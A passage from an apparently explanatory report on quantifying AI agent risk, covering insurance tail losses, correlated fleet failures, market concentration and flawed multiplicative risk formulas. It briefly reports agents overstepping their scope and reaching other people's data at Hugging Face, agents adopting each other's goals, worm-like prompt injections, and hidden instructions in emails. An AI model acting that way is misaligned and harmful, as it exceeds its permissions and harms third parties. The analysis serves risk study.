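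They still find the result reassuring, since five natural disasters in the past 20 years cost over $100 billion each and insurers survived them. Trout and colleagues, however, expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI catastrophes above $50 billion. The curve is also based on claims from before agents could break into hardened networks on their own, so it may be out of date for the events in its last rows.

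For a single number, an assessor can use the mean of the worst cases, which insurers call expected shortfall or CVaR. For the bakery's three scenarios, the worst 1% of years consist of the 0.1% with a leak, at €400,000, and 0.9% with a loss of €8,000:

mean of the worst 1% = (0.001 × €400,000 + 0.009 × €8,000) / 0.01 = €47,200

This figure is far more informative about the leak than the expected loss of €1,200 a year. Xu and colleagues calculate a similar figure from the worst 5% of cases and add it to the premium. They also use it to judge safeguards, and report that intervening before risky actions reduced it by 72% across 1,000 logged coding runs.

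Like the ordinary mean, the mean of the worst cases is infinite if α is 1 or less. A quantile, such as the loss that the bakery exceeds in no more than one year in 100, is always finite. But here it is €8,000, and it would still be €8,000 if the leak cost €40 million, whereas the mean of the worst 1% would rise to €4 million. A quantile is therefore dangerous to rely on alone. It is better to report the curve, provided that the assessor marks where the data end and the extrapolation begins.

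### Whether the worst incidents are getting worse

Although incidents per unit of usage appear to have fallen, Trout and colleagues think the most severe incidents are getting worse. They describe the typical incident of 2022 as an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect some of the wrongful-death suits against AI developers to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. They also cite experiments in which models' capabilities improved faster than their reliability, and models that find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser.

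These examples show that AI systems can now be involved in much larger losses, but they are weak evidence of a trend in agent incidents. The lawsuits mostly concern the output of chatbots and search engines, not actions that an agent took, and a loss claimed in a lawsuit is not yet proven. The security flaws show only what harm an incident could cause.

The largest recorded loss also tends to grow with the number of incidents. For Pareto losses, the largest of n typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). Trout and colleagues' index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, about a fourfold rise. With the α of 0.74 from the cyber data, that rise would make the largest loss six or seven times as large, even if each incident were no more dangerous than before. The increase from an airline refund to tens of millions of dollars is much bigger, but it is based on a few hand-picked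 cases.

The harm investigators have found from agents has mostly been small, which people who doubt the trend can cite as evidence. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no real event had been as severe as their scenarios, and no one has shown that the later breaches of Hugging Face and Medicare came close. The UN's scientific panel still treated the largest of the 2026 cases as an early warning, according to Bouke, and called for incident reporting like that already used in aviation and medicine.

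Larger collections of incidents don't establish how severe harm can be. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but this count doesn't measure how severe they were. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. They warn against reading this share as a risk, because it depends on which reports they found. In the full collection, only five of the 285 vulnerability reports and research demonstrations involved harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of attacks or failures in use.

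A run of small harms would not be surprising even if the tail were very heavy. At α = 0.74, half of all losses are less than 2.6 times the smallest one, so most incidents would look minor until a severe one occurred. To tell a heavy tail from a light one, assessors need to know how much the people harmed in each incident lost. Kumar and colleagues had a field for financial loss in their registry, but they left it out of the analysis because so few reports gave a figure.

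## What changes when many agents can fail together?

A loss can be severe because one agent does something terrible, or because thousands of agents make the same small mistake on the same day. One bakery's unapproved order is a nuisance to one printer, but if every business with the same purchasing software places unapproved orders at once, some printers may go bankrupt. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for many losses that arise at once from one shared cause.

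Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 0.001 chance of an out-of-scope effect on any given day. The average is one effect a day, however the agents are connected. But the connections determine how the effects are spread over time:

| How the agents fail | Chance that any fail on a given day | Average number that fail when any do |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one each day | 100% | 1 |
| Independently | 63% | 1.6 |
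| A shared defect appears on 1% of days and trips one agent in ten | 1% | 100 |
| Only all together | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The 63% is 1 − 0.999^1000. The average, which is the product of the last two columns, is one in every row, so an assessor who reports only the average can't distinguish a few mistakes occurring steadily from a disaster every three years or so.

Even a weak connection matters in a large group. If p is each agent's chance of failing and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two agents, the standard deviation of the number of failures among N agents is:

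√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

For the 1,000 agents, this spread is about 1 if ρ = 0, 3.3 if ρ = 0.01, and 10 if ρ = 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice when testing two agents side by side, but it more than triples the spread. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that adding agents to a fleet reduces the importance of a fault in one agent's own model, but not of a fault in a shared model, which reaches the whole fleet at any size.

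When agents fail together, a third party may be affected more than any operator. Suppose a printing company has 40 business customers, and each customer's agent has a 10% chance per year of placing an unapproved order that costs the company €4,000. The company would lose an average of €16,000 a year. If the agents fail independently, it will almost never get more than ten such orders in a year. If they all fail together, it has a 10% chance each year of getting 40 at once and losing €160,000. Each customer's risk assessment would look the same in both cases.

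### Bounds for a group of agents

Bouke extends F(K), the chance that one agent has an out-of-scope effect within K steps, to a group of N agents. If the agents are independent, the chance that at least one of them has such an effect is:

1 − (1 − F(K))^N

Without that assumption, the chance can lie anywhere between two bounds:

F(K) ≤ chance of at least one ≤ the smaller of 1 and N × F(K)

The lower bound applies if the agents fail only together, and the upper bound if no two ever do. For ten purchasing agents with an F(20) of 3.1% each, the probability that at least one fails is between 3.1% and 31%, and is 27% if failures are independent. A shared cause would usually lower this probability, so assuming independence tends to overestimate it. But the formula leaves out how many agents fail, which matters more here.

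Bouke allows the independence formula only if the agents don't share findings, one agent ending doesn't stop the others, and someone has established independence or designed the system to ensure it. Preventing communication between the agents isn't enough. If ten agents ask the same printers for the same boxes at an impossible price, they all get stuck for the same reason, even if none has any information about the others.

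Ten agents with 20 steps each also pose a different risk from one agent with 200 steps. With the bakery's numbers for an impossible task, one agent with 200 steps has about a 9% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect, because it will probably stop safely first. Ten independent agents with 20 steps each have a 47% chance of causing at least one, because an agent that stops safely doesn't prevent the others from overstepping. The two figures would match if the agents took turns and the first one to finish, stop or overstep ended the task for all of them. So an operator that runs several agents on one task should probably stop them all when one reports that the task is impossible.

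When agents pass findings to each other, the probabilities at each step can change, so Bouke treats the idea that they work as one agent with a larger step budget as a hypothesis to test. A shared answer may let more agents finish properly, while a shared password may let more of them overstep. In the Hugging Face incident, agents also adopted goals from one another. The test is whether a group that shares findings has more out-of-scope effects than the formula predicts for a group that doesn't, given the same total number of steps.

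### What the agents have in common

The most obvious shared cause is the model. Human buyers make mistakes too, but a model update can change the judgement of many buying agents overnight. Trout and colleagues give the example of a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering. OpenAI withdrew it a week later, after many users found it went too far, for instance by reinforcing delusions. A shared change need not involve a flaw. A new version may be able to do things the old one couldn't, or a developer may retire a model and force thousands of businesses to switch in the same month.

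Software around the model can also make many agents fail together. If the bakery's software vendor accidentally changes the default from "prepare the order" to "place the order", the mistake reaches all its customers, whichever models they use. Researchers found a vulnerability in Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for building business agents, that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on it. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services on which agents run, according to Trout and colleagues. A cloud outage mostly stops agents from acting, so it harms the people who rely on them more than it harms strangers like the printer.

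Agents with nothing else in common may still read the same misleading input. A fraudster who gets a fake printer listed in a popular trade directory could deceive purchasing agents from many vendors at once. Researchers have also demonstrated prompt injections that spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. Trout and colleagues report no major loss from such attacks so far.

Using models from different companies should make shared failures less likely, but perhaps by less than one would hope. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on overlapping data may arrive at similar strategies without any coordination. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices were much more alike than people's when there was no reward for agreeing or disagreeing. When there was a reward for choosing differently from others, people did far better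 than the models.

There is also some direct evidence of shared errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents running 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification. The programs had substantial failures in common. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, found that failures were more correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weaker models from the same company. Whether this holds outside finance is an open question. If it does, better models could fail less often, but their failures could be more likely to coincide.

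This affects how much a backup is worth. Suppose that a model and its backup each fail on 1% of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of tasks. With a correlation of 0.3, both fail on:

0.01² + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.3%

That is about 30 times as often.

### How concentrated the market is

The best-known figures on how many businesses share a model come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It gives each developer's share of what businesses spend on access to models through programming interfaces:

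| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All three | 88% | 95% |

The change is larger than the total suggests. The chance that two randomly chosen dollars of this spending went to the same developer, which is roughly the sum of the developers' squared shares, rose from 28% to 41%.

Concentration makes the largest possible failure bigger, even when the expected number of affected firms stays the same. Suppose that 1,000 firms each use one developer's model, and that each developer has a 1% chance per year of releasing a version that makes all its customers' agents overstep. The expected number of affected firms is ten a year, however the firms are divided among developers. The largest single event would affect 550 firms with the 2026 shares and one developer serving the remaining 5%, but only 50 with 20 developers of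 equal size. Small events would be more frequent with 20 developers, because the chance of at least one bad release in a year rises from about 4% to 18%.

Spending is a poor measure of how many agents share a model. Trout and colleagues write that three developers account for over 80% of deployments, but the figures in their source, the 2025 edition of Menlo's report, are shares of spending. Cheap models make up a much larger share of usage than of spending. In the 2026 report, open-source models account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage.

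A few heavy users also dominate the spending. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses payment data from American customers of Ramp, a business expense management company, and reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the other 99% switched developers, the spending shares might hardly change, but the switch would matter a great deal to the third parties those businesses deal with.

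Other surveys rank a different company first. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a survey of 100 large companies in which OpenAI had about 56% of spending. The venture capital firm that ran the survey, a16z, has invested in OpenAI, so each investor's survey ranked its own portfolio company first. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on 162 businesses that named their main platform for building agents. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11%, which makes the market for agent platforms look less concentrated than the market for models. But an agent may depend on both a platform and a model, and a failure in either could affect many agents at once.

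Many businesses pay more than one developer. In Kharazian's data, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 56.8% paid for any AI at all. The overlap must therefore be at least:

44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

So at least half of the businesses that pay for AI pay both companies. In the a16z survey, 81% of the large companies used three or more families of models. Using several models doesn't mean that a company has a working backup. A bakery that writes its website with one model and buys its boxes with another depends on both, and may not be able to replace either.

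### Catastrophe models without a map

To estimate what a hurricane could cost, insurers simulate storms and count the insured houses in each path. The damage from a faulty software update doesn't follow a geographic path, so insurers who model cyber catastrophes group customers by what they share, such as an operating system, cloud provider, payment system or supplier.

Zeller and Scherer (2024), in *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?*, write a firm's rate of incidents as a sum:

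rate for one firm = rate of its own incidents + rate of events from each shared weakness it has

For the bakery's agent, an assessor might estimate 0.10 incidents a year from the bakery's own instructions and settings, 0.02 from faults in the model and 0.01 from faults in the vendor's software, for a total of 0.13. A neighbouring bakery with the same vendor and model may also have a rate of 0.13, but 0.03 of that comes from faults the two bakeries share. Adding up the firms' rates gives the expected number of incidents. To estimate the chance of a very bad year, the assessor has to simulate each shared event once and apply it to every firm that has the weakness.

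Assessing the risk that many agents fail together requires records of which incidents had the same cause. Zeller and Scherer use an invented portfolio of ten firms to show what happens when these records are incomplete. On average, each year has one event that hits a single firm, one that hits two firms, and so on up to one that hits all ten, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 incidents. They suppose that the insurer records every incident but only sometimes links an incident to its shared cause.

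| Chance of linking an incident to its shared cause | Expected incidents per year | Exceeded in at most 1 year in 20 | Exceeded in at most 1 year in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55 | 90 | 113 |
| 50% | 55 | 76 | 90 |
| 0% | 55 | 68 | 76 |

An insurer that never recorded shared causes would prepare for 76 incidents in a very bad year, when it should prepare for 113. Incomplete records also rarely show large events at their full size. An insurer with a 50% chance of linking each incident to its shared cause would correctly record only 1 in 1,024 events that hit all ten firms (0.5^10). The others would look like smaller events plus some unrelated incidents.

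The insurer still counts every incident, so the average stays correct and the price of each policy looks right. The error is dangerous because nothing seems wrong until a bad year arrives. Zeller and Scherer's rates are only an illustration, so the error in a real portfolio could be much larger or smaller. Its direction is more certain, provided that insurers overlook real links more often than they imagine false ones.

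Some shared causes are easier to recognise than others. In early 2021, attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and hit an estimated 60,000 organisations. Insurers could connect the claims because the attacks were in the news and happened within a few months. A flaw in Windows' printing software later that year was harder to trace, because an attacker could use it to enter one system and do the damage in another, much later.

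Agent incidents will often be more like the printing flaw. A bakery that finds 20,000 unwanted boxes at its door may report that "the agent ordered by mistake". It may not know which model its vendor uses, let alone that the vendor changed the model the day before. A useful incident record would include the version of the model, the version of the software around it and the input just before the mistake. Without these details, reports from 500 bakeries would look like separate accidents even if they had the same cause. Trout and colleagues propose an industry database that records both versions and any root causes that investigators identify.

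### How large the risk is now

Trout and colleagues judge the accumulation risk from AI to be currently "low or manageable through exclusions". Exclusions are policy terms that remove cover for certain losses, such as those from a large outage at a model developer. They reason that one failure is unlikely to hit a large share of an insurer's customers because most deployments are narrow and the market is young. They expect the risk to grow quickly as businesses depend more on a few developers and give agents more important work.

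In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no public product that covers losses when one model failure affects many policyholders. They are more worried about the kind of risk than its present size. They think it differs from ordinary correlated losses, such as those from a hurricane, because a bad model update has no trigger outside the insured businesses and no obvious measure of severity like wind speed.

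Trout and colleagues' judgement is plausible for insurers today, but several of their reasons are weak. They note that most developers of agent products keep a backup model from another company. A backup helps if the main model goes offline, but not if the model keeps running and starts placing orders without approval, because nothing triggers the switch. They also point out, correctly, that frequent updates limit how long old flaws can do harm, but each update can also introduce a new flaw everywhere at once.

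The market is also growing fast. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI reached $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion the year before. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, agent traffic has grown 37-fold since it overtook human traffic in February. The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, three years without a major shared loss would be compatible with a true rate of about one a year.

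Exclusions make the risk manageable only for the insurer. If a policy excludes failures of the underlying model, the bakery must pay for the boxes itself. If hundreds of bakeries can't pay, the printers bear the loss. Insurers' accounts can therefore show little accumulated risk even when third parties carry a lot of it.

Leung and colleagues are right that there is no agreed measure of how severe a model failure is, and this is a serious obstacle to modelling such failures. But they overstate how unusual the problem is. They count power-grid outages among the ordinary correlated losses, although many outages start with a fault inside the grid. Cyber insurers have modelled failures at shared software suppliers for years. A severity scale also seems possible in principle, since a developer could count how many agents called the faulty version, for how long, and with what permissions.

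They also assume that everyone who uses a failed model suffers a loss at the same time, but a flaw that appears only when an agent handles Portuguese tax forms would leave most bakeries untouched. As the table of 1,000 agents shows, a defect that affects one agent in ten is bad in a different way from one that affects them all. Finally, they call the maximum loss unbounded because the number of users is large and growing. Each policy has a limit, so an insurer's total loss does too, although the printers' losses do not. With 10,000 policies of $10 million each, the insurer's maximum loss is $100 billion, which is more than private insurers are likely to cover.

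The two positions are compatible, since a risk can be small now and still be of a kind that insurers can't handle when it grows. Leung and colleagues say they would be proved wrong if a large failure at a model developer caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market. But if insurers have excluded such failures from coverage by then, the market could avoid disruption while the losses fall on everyone else, so a better test would also count uninsured losses.

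Better estimates need data on what share of agents depends on the same models, cloud services, tools and data sources. Trout and colleagues want this data and say that nobody tracks it systematically. As of July 2026, they were still calling for formal scenarios of AI catastrophes with estimated losses, like those that already exist for cyberattacks.

Operators and vendors can learn something about their own case with less effort. The bakery can ask its vendor which model the agent uses and whether all customers get a new version on the same day. If the vendor has 1,000 customers and first gives each update to ten of them for a week, a defect that is noticed within days will reach those ten firms but not the other 990.

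## Does multiplying probability, exposure and severity still give the right answer?

Multiplying average probability, exposure and severity can misestimate an agent's risk by a factor of almost 50, even if all three averages are exactly right. Here the averages are how often the agent oversteps, how many third parties it then reaches and how much each of them loses. The same method works tolerably well for a drone over farmland.

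### When multiplication is safe

Splitting a probability into steps is always valid, as long as each step takes account of the ones before it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for authorising AI systems, writes the expected loss from a failure as:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average loss when a failure does harm

The bar in the formula means "given". The purchasing agent had an out-of-scope effect in 3.1% of its runs. If a fifth of those effects harm third parties, and the harmful ones cost €500 on average, the expected loss is 0.031 × 0.2 × €500 = €3.10 per run. This calculation doesn't assume that the factors are independent. If 31 runs in 1,000 go wrong and a fifth of those do harm, then 6.2 runs in 1,000 do harm, whatever the reason. Srivastava calls the formula an identity and says it is not a validated forecasting model.

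The €500 is the total loss to everyone affected. An assessor who splits it further, into the number of parties and the loss to each, needs more care. Suppose that 99% of an agent's failures reach one party, who loses $100, and that the other 1% reach 1,000 parties, who lose $10,000 each:

average number of parties = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99

average loss to each = 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199

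product of the averages = 10.99 × $199 ≈ $2,187 per failure

true average = 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × 1,000 × $10,000 = $100,099 per failure

The product is about 46 times too low because the failures that reach the most parties also cost each party the most. In general:

true average = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is about $97,912. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only when the covariance is zero, meaning the two quantities are uncorrelated.

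The mistake is easy to make because $199 is a correct average, but it counts each failure once, and the calculation needs an average that counts each victim once. The 100 failures reach 1,099 parties, 1,000 of whom lose $10,000 each, so the average victim loses about $9,108. Multiplying that by 10.99, the average number of parties per failure, gives the true average loss per failure. An assessor who works from an incident log, with one line per incident, will tend to find the $199, while one who works from a claims file, with one line per claimant, will find the $9,108.

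Correlation can also make the product too high, as when failures that reach more parties cost each one less. Suppose 99% of failures reach one party and cost it $10,000, while the other 1% reach 1,000 parties and cost each of them $100. Multiplying average exposure by average severity gives about $108,800 per failure, ten times the true average of $10,900.

Multiplying averages can also rank two agents in the wrong order. If every failure of a second agent reaches 20 parties and costs each of them $200, the total is $4,000 per failure. An assessor comparing the products would prefer the first agent, at $2,187, even though it actually costs 25 times as much as the second.

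An assessor who has only the averages can still set a ceiling if there is a limit to what any one party can lose. With a limit of $10,000, the true average can't exceed 10.99 × $10,000 = $109,900. This ceiling is crude, but in this example it is far closer to the true average than the product of the averages is.

### Why an agent's factors move together

An agent fails by taking an action, and its choice of action affects probability, exposure and severity together. A drone's motor, by contrast, fails for reasons that have little to do with how many people are underneath. If the purchasing agent emails the invoices to the whole address book, nothing blocks the message, 20,000 customers lose some privacy, and nobody can recall the email. If it places an unapproved order instead, the bank may refuse the payment, the order reaches only one printer, and the manager may have time to cancel.

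An attacker can also raise all three factors. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, start from the formula that banks use for loans, which multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults, the share of the debt that the bank then loses, and the amount owed at that point. That amount tends to rise just as the borrower gets into trouble, which banks call wrong-way risk. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the problem is worse with agents, because an attack makes harmful actions more likely, suppresses the detection that would allow a recovery, and activates permissions that normally lie dormant.

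In Nagaraj and Lee's worked example, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks triggered only 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%. They chose the parameters as illustrations, so the factor of 2.1 is weak evidence of the size of the error for any real agent.

Some new risk formulas still multiply their factors. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) multiplies a threat's frequency, reachability, exploitability, severity and potential for amplification, then divides by the strength of the controls. This division implies that doubling the strength of the controls halves the risk, whether they stop the worst failures or only trivial ones.

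The loss-of-control score from Huang and colleagues has a related weakness, because it averages a model's results for motive, capability and evasion over different tasks before multiplying the three. Suppose a model scores 1 on all three in half of all situations and 0 on all three in the rest. Its score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, although the dangerous combination is present half the time. The score could also be 0.125 if the three high scores never occurred together, in which case there would be no danger. Huang and colleagues also allow using only the scores relevant to a given scenario, which seems better.

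### Which assumptions survive online

The methods for drones, rockets and cars assume that harm stays within a bounded area. That assumption fails for any agent with an open web browser or an unrestricted mailbox. The operator can restore a boundary by limiting the agent's permissions, but this boundary is less dependable than a drone's maximum range because a more capable model may get around it.

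They also assume that somebody knows how many people are in the area. A list of the parties an agent's permissions already reach can be as good as a census, but any count of the parties beyond that list is mostly guesswork.

The unit of time is the easiest part to fix, since an assessor can count runs or steps instead of flight hours. Doubling the number of runs of the same kind still roughly doubles the expected number of out-of-scope effects, but doubling the number of steps within a run usually increases it by less. Bouke warns against treating a rate measured at one budget as a hazard per attempt.

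Nagaraj and Lee are wrong that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the chance of a harmful action when the hazard per step is small. With a 1% hazard per step, their own formula gives a 9.6% chance for ten steps and 18.2% for 20, which is a little less than double.

Physics limits the harm a falling drone can do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, contrast advanced AI with a rocket, which may fail catastrophically but only within well-understood limits. They think AI systems can change the context in which they operate, which could leave the harm unbounded. An operator can still limit some of the harm. For example, a prepaid card with €6,000 on it caps what the purchasing agent can spend, but doesn't stop it from ordering on credit or leaking information.

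The last assumption, that failures hit targets at random, is the hardest to defend. Suppose one of 100 servers has no password. A failure that hits a server at random gets in 1% of the time, while an agent that tries every server always gets in. An agent can do this without intending harm, just by looking for a route that works or for the place where the answer is, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A place that holds the answer to one task often holds other people's data too.

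Terrorism analysts faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Several methods for protecting US infrastructure used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations among the three factors and that the resulting risks can't be added. For example, an attacker prefers targets that are both crowded and poorly guarded, and extra guards at one station may send the attacker to another.

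The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that threat, vulnerability and consequence were a suitable way to break risk into parts, but that their product was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Similarly, probability, exposure and severity still seem to be the right things to ask about for agents, even where assessors shouldn't multiply their averages.

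*How PRA Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) goes further and disputes that conditional probabilities work as well for terrorism as for natural hazards and engineered systems. Multiplying them is still valid arithmetic, but an adversary who learns about a safeguard changes their values. Srivastava likewise concedes that attempts to misuse an AI system respond to its controls, so a measured rate holds only for the version and amount of effort tested.

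### What safeguards and updates do to the factors

A safeguard can change more than one factor at once. In the $100,099 example, a filter that stopped every small failure would cut the failure rate by 99% but the expected loss by only 0.1%. An assessor who lowered the probability and kept the old averages for exposure and severity would wrongly report a 99% reduction in expected loss. By contrast, requiring a person to approve irreversible actions may hardly change the number of failures, but it makes the remaining ones milder.

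The effect of a safeguard is also uncertain. Srivastava suggests running the same failures with the safeguard on and off, and gives an invented result in which 12 of 40 failures caused harm without it and one of 80 did with it. Comparing these rates directly gives a 96% reduction in the chance of harm, from 30% to 1.25%. Srivastava instead divides the highest plausible rate with the safeguard by the lowest plausible rate without it. This gives a ratio of 0.41, so a cautious assessor would credit the safeguard with a reduction of only 59%.

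Two safeguards are harder still to assess. Suppose the bank misses 10% of the bakery's unapproved orders and the manager misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 2%. If nobody knows how the mistakes are related, the chance that both miss an order could be anything from zero to 10%, the upper end being the case where the manager misses every order the bank misses. Srivastava would use the whole range unless someone has shown that the safeguards fail independently, ideally by testing with both degraded at once.

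New versions change the factors without anyone intending it. Under Srivastava's scheme, each piece of evidence comes with a list of the parts of the system it depends on. A major change to the model would invalidate evidence that depends critically on it, while evidence that depends on it only peripherally would need a review. If the bakery's vendor installs a new model, the bakery would have to test again how often the agent oversteps, but it wouldn't have to recount the customers in the mailbox. This saves work, but only if the list of dependencies is right. A stronger model can increase the number of parties within reach, and the bakery would miss that if it had listed exposure as depending only on the mailbox. Nobody has yet tested whether the scheme improves decisions.

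### Separate scenarios, networks and bands

The simplest fix is to use Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios. The assessor gives each kind of failure its own row, estimates probability, exposure and severity for that row, multiplies them, and adds up the results. With small and large failures in separate rows, the total is exactly $100,099, because exposure and severity no longer vary within a row. Some variation always remains in practice, so the assessor should split a row again if its worst cases both affect more victims and harm each victim more than the rest.

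In their 2026 workshop paper on open problems, Jackson and colleagues describe a six-step version of this approach that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. Experts estimate how often somebody starts an attack, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed and how much damage follows. A Monte Carlo simulation then turns their estimates into a range for the yearly damage.

The experts' uncertainty can reintroduce correlation. Suppose they think a model is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% success rate at each of two steps. The average is 30% per step, so multiplying gives 9%. But if a model that is good at one step is also good at the other, the chance of completing both is either 1% or 25%, which averages 13%. The relative gap widens with more steps. Jackson and colleagues expect this kind of correlation, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also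 good at evading detection. They report that most current risk models nevertheless assume independent parameters, and that this assumption is "rarely justified".

A Bayesian network represents such connections explicitly, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. The table below gives an invented example of a small network in which one cause, hidden instructions in a supplier's email, affects everything else.

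| | Email with hidden instructions | Ordinary email |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 1% | 99% |
| Chance that the agent oversteps | 50% | 2% |
| Third parties reached if it does | 20 | 1 |
| Loss to each | €200 | €100 |
| Contribution to expected loss per run | €20.00 | €1.98 |

The expected loss is €21.98 per run. Suppose the bakery buys a filter that catches half of the emails with hidden instructions. The agent then oversteps in 2.24% of runs instead of 2.48%, a fall of about 10%. But the expected loss falls by 45%, to €11.99, because the failures the filter prevents are the ones that reach the most people and cost them the most. The bakery can also use the network to infer the cause of a failure. If it learns only that the agent has overstepped, the chance that the email contained hidden instructions rises from 1% to about 20%.

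With a single cause, this is just a list of two scenarios. A network is more useful when there are many causes. Ten causes that are each either present or absent make 1,024 combinations, but a network needs estimates only for the direct links between them. That advantage disappears if all ten affect the same event directly, because that event's table then needs 1,024 rows. The number of possible correlations also grows quickly, from ten pairs among five parameters to 45 among ten.

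Standard networks can't contain loops either, meaning chains of arrows that lead back to where they started. If the agent's mistakes make the manager check more closely, and her checks change what the agent does, the assessor needs a separate copy of the diagram for each period. Jackson and colleagues consider such extensions feasible but demanding, because each copy adds more numbers to estimate.

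Wisakanto and colleagues make fewer demands on the data. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the method developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and ask for bands instead of exact figures. There are six bands for severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine for likelihood. Each likelihood band covers roughly one or more powers of ten, from better than one in ten down to less than one in a trillion. The assessor works through the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, the tools and access that it has, and the parts of society that it could affect. For each, the assessor writes out a path to harm and estimates the steps conditionally:

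P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

The assessor uses each test result as partial evidence for the step it tested. If a red team gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, the assessor records that rate and the test conditions under the filter step only. A table then converts each pair of severity and likelihood bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Because each scenario keeps its own likelihood and severity, this method avoids multiplying averages taken over different scenarios.

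Using bands makes the result less precise. If an assessor can place each of three steps only within a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere within a factor of 1,000. When several scenarios fall under the same heading, the heading gets the highest risk level among them. This prevents averaging from hiding a severe scenario, but 100 scenarios at that level give the heading the same level as one would. A separate table of all the scenarios shows the difference, so a reader should look at both. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that two teams may not reproduce each other's results exactly. They also warn that a full assessment takes more time and expertise than many organisations have.

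The 22 experts at the workshop did not choose a single best structure. According to Jackson and colleagues, there is no consensus on which structure suits which AI risk, and different decisions need different models. A network is a natural choice for estimating whether a system has crossed a limit, since it can combine several kinds of evidence into one probability. Step-by-step scenarios make it easier to see where a safeguard would interrupt an attack. The paper also describes Wisakanto's method as a robust basis for both. Jackson, Murray and Wisakanto are all among the paper's co-authors, so the comparison is not neutral, but the paper openly describes the weaknesses of each approach.

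Jackson and colleagues favour using several models at once. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but both show that one safeguard is worth more than another, which may be all the decision requires. This is sensible, but models can also give the same answer because they share a mistake. If three models all assume that exposure and severity are uncorrelated, all three could lead to choosing the wrong agent.

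Workshop participants also pointed out that any list of scenarios is incomplete, so many of these estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can show that an agent is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

All these repairs start from something going wrong, whether an attack, a misused capability or an agent that oversteps its limits. Safety engineers who study whole systems object that some accidents don't start that way.

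Suppose a manager at the bakery chain orders 20,000 cake boxes by phone at nine in the morning. The stock system updates overnight, so at noon the purchasing agent still sees a shortage and prepares a second order, which another manager approves. The printer makes 40,000 boxes, and the chain refuses to pay for half of them. The agent stayed within its scope, the stock system updated on schedule, and both managers followed the rules. Because no part failed, an assessor who multiplied the parts' failure rates would not count this loss.

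System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe, for instance because a controller gives it too late or not at all, and works out what could cause that. For the bakery, the unsafe command is the second manager's approval, and the cause is feedback that arrives a day late. The remedy is to show orders in progress next to the stock figures, which no estimate of the agent's error rate would have suggested.

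Barrett and colleagues applied this approach to loss of control in 2025. They stress that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. They provide prompts that help an analyst find the causes in each part of a control loop, and they test the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover one simple arrangement. Barrett and colleagues leave three kinds of system for later work: those with several agents, those with no single controller, and those with AI that modifies itself. The first two are common on the open internet.

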